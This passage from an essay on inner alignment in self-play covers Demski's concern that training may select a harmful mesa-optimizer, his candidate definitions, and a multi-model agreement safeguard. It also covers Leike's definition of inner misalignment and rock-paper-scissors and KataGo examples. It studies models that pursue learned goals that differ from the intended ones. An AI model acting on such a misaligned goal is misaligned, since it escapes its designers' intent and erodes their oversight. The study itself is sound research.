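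Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a different starting point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He sees the central problem as the lack of a strong argument that training will not produce a harmful mesa-optimizer. A large space of possible models will contain some harmful ones, and some of those will score well in training. Because training selects models that score well, it may select a harmful one.

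This reasoning carries over to self-play, because it needs models to score well on something but not always on the same thing. A harmful model that did well against each new opponent would survive every change in the current objective. What we lack is a precise definition of the models to rule out. Demski prefers definitions that cover more than the actual danger, so that excluding everything they cover would also exclude the danger, and considers several:

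- **Generalization error.** Any serious error in a new situation counts. The 60/20/20 player fails if the test includes an opponent that always plays paper. KataGo makes few such errors in ordinary games, where large rings are rare.
- **Weighted error.** Errors count for more when they do more damage. This suits KataGo better, since an adversary can bring about a rare error in game after game.
- **Heavy computation.** A system counts if it does a lot of planning after training. The 60/20/20 player only has to pick a move at random, so it passes. KataGo fails because of its search, even though programmers wrote that search.
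- **Explicit goals.** A system counts if it contains a compressed representation of a goal. The 60/20/20 player contains none, and nobody has found one in KataGo's network.

The tests for computation and explicit goals do not require a base objective, but they would not show that a goal is wrong. The two tests for error require a standard of correct behaviour. In Go, the rules can supply that standard for any position, but in rock-paper-scissors there is no correct move until we know how the opponent plays.

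Demski also discusses a safeguard that consults many models and acts only when they agree. If at least one model is harmless and always right, a harmful model can block a decision but cannot control it. The same safeguard could prevent mistakes in Go, but only if at least one of the programs could handle rings. Several programs trained by self-play might all share KataGo's weakness and agree on a losing move.

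### Learning within an episode

Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher, gives a more specific definition in *What is inner alignment?*. It concerns systems that learn how to learn. In each training episode, the system gets a new task and has to improve at it over several attempts. Training scores its performance afterwards, but the system receives no reward while it works, so it has to infer what counts as success from other clues. According to Leike, the system is inner misaligned if the reward function it has implicitly learned differs from the desired one on new tasks after training.

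One of Leike's examples is a language model that learns board games from written rules. In each training episode, it reads the rules of a new game and plays a few rounds against a fixed opponent. Later, people describe a game of their own in an unfamiliar way, and the model misunderstands what counts as winning. It may then plan skilfully towards the wrong goal. Replacing the fixed opponent with a copy of the model doesn't change what counts as winning in each game. Leike's definition therefore still applies under self-play, because it compares the model's understanding of the goal with the actual goal of the game.

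However, Leike's definition applies only to systems that have to infer their task. It does not cover the 60/20/20 player, which learns nothing during a game, or KataGo, which always has the goal of winning at Go and does not have to infer it. We could make the definition apply to rock-paper-scissors by describing a variant in which the loser scores the point. A player that understood the rules but still tried to win rounds in the usual way would then be inner misaligned.

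Leike also points out that a system can cause its own misalignment. If the board-game model used toxic language, it might drive away some users and attract others who prefer different games, whose rules it misunderstands. Self-play creates a similar feedback loop, because a player's improvement changes the opponents it meets. Leike proposes detecting such changes and retraining the system with a reward function that remains trustworthy in the new situations. KataGo had a trustworthy reward in the rules of Go, but after researchers retrained it against nine adversaries in turn, new adversaries still beat it. This does not refute Leike, because KataGo's failure was probably a capability problem, but it suggests that a correct reward may not be enough when the new situations come from an opponent that keeps learning.

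### Badly chosen or badly learned

We can test which definitions preserve the distinction between outer and inner failures by building the same player in two ways. Suppose two teams both want an unexploitable rock-paper-scissors player. One team trains a network to imitate a person who plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The other starts with a player that chooses rock 80% of the time and paper 20%, and trains it against a best-responding opponent. That opponent always plays paper, so training moves probability from rock to scissors. The team stops when the player reaches the same 60/20/20 mix. The two players now behave identically, but the first has perfectly learned a badly chosen objective, while the second has not finished learning a suitable one.

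| Standard | Imitator | Player whose training stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | Badly chosen, fully learned | Well chosen, partly learned |
| Designers' intentions | 0.4 short | 0.4 short |
| Behavioural objective | Same as the other player's | Same as the imitator's |
| Training story | Imitation was the wrong method | Training was too short |
| Turner's account | Rewards taught it to imitate | Rewards taught it to counter paper |

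Any definition based only on the finished player and the designers' intentions must treat the two players alike. A training story or Turner's account can explain why they arose differently, but neither requires dividing the failures into inner and outer. The distinction is useful in practice because more training would help only one of the teams. The imitator would stay at 60/20/20, while the other player would move towards choosing each move equally often.

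Self-play could produce the same 60/20/20 player, but with more training the player would keep changing, and its exploitability would keep rising and falling without settling at zero. Perfect learning at any one moment would not help, because the best response to the current copy is to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1. The objective changes from one moment to the next, so calling it badly chosen would describe only the objective at that moment.

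The same test is hard to apply to KataGo. Its weakness to new attacks after further training could mean that the network had not fully learned to defend its rings, or that each adversary played too narrowly to teach it how. Each round of training changed both the network and the games it learned from, so the results do not distinguish between the two explanations.
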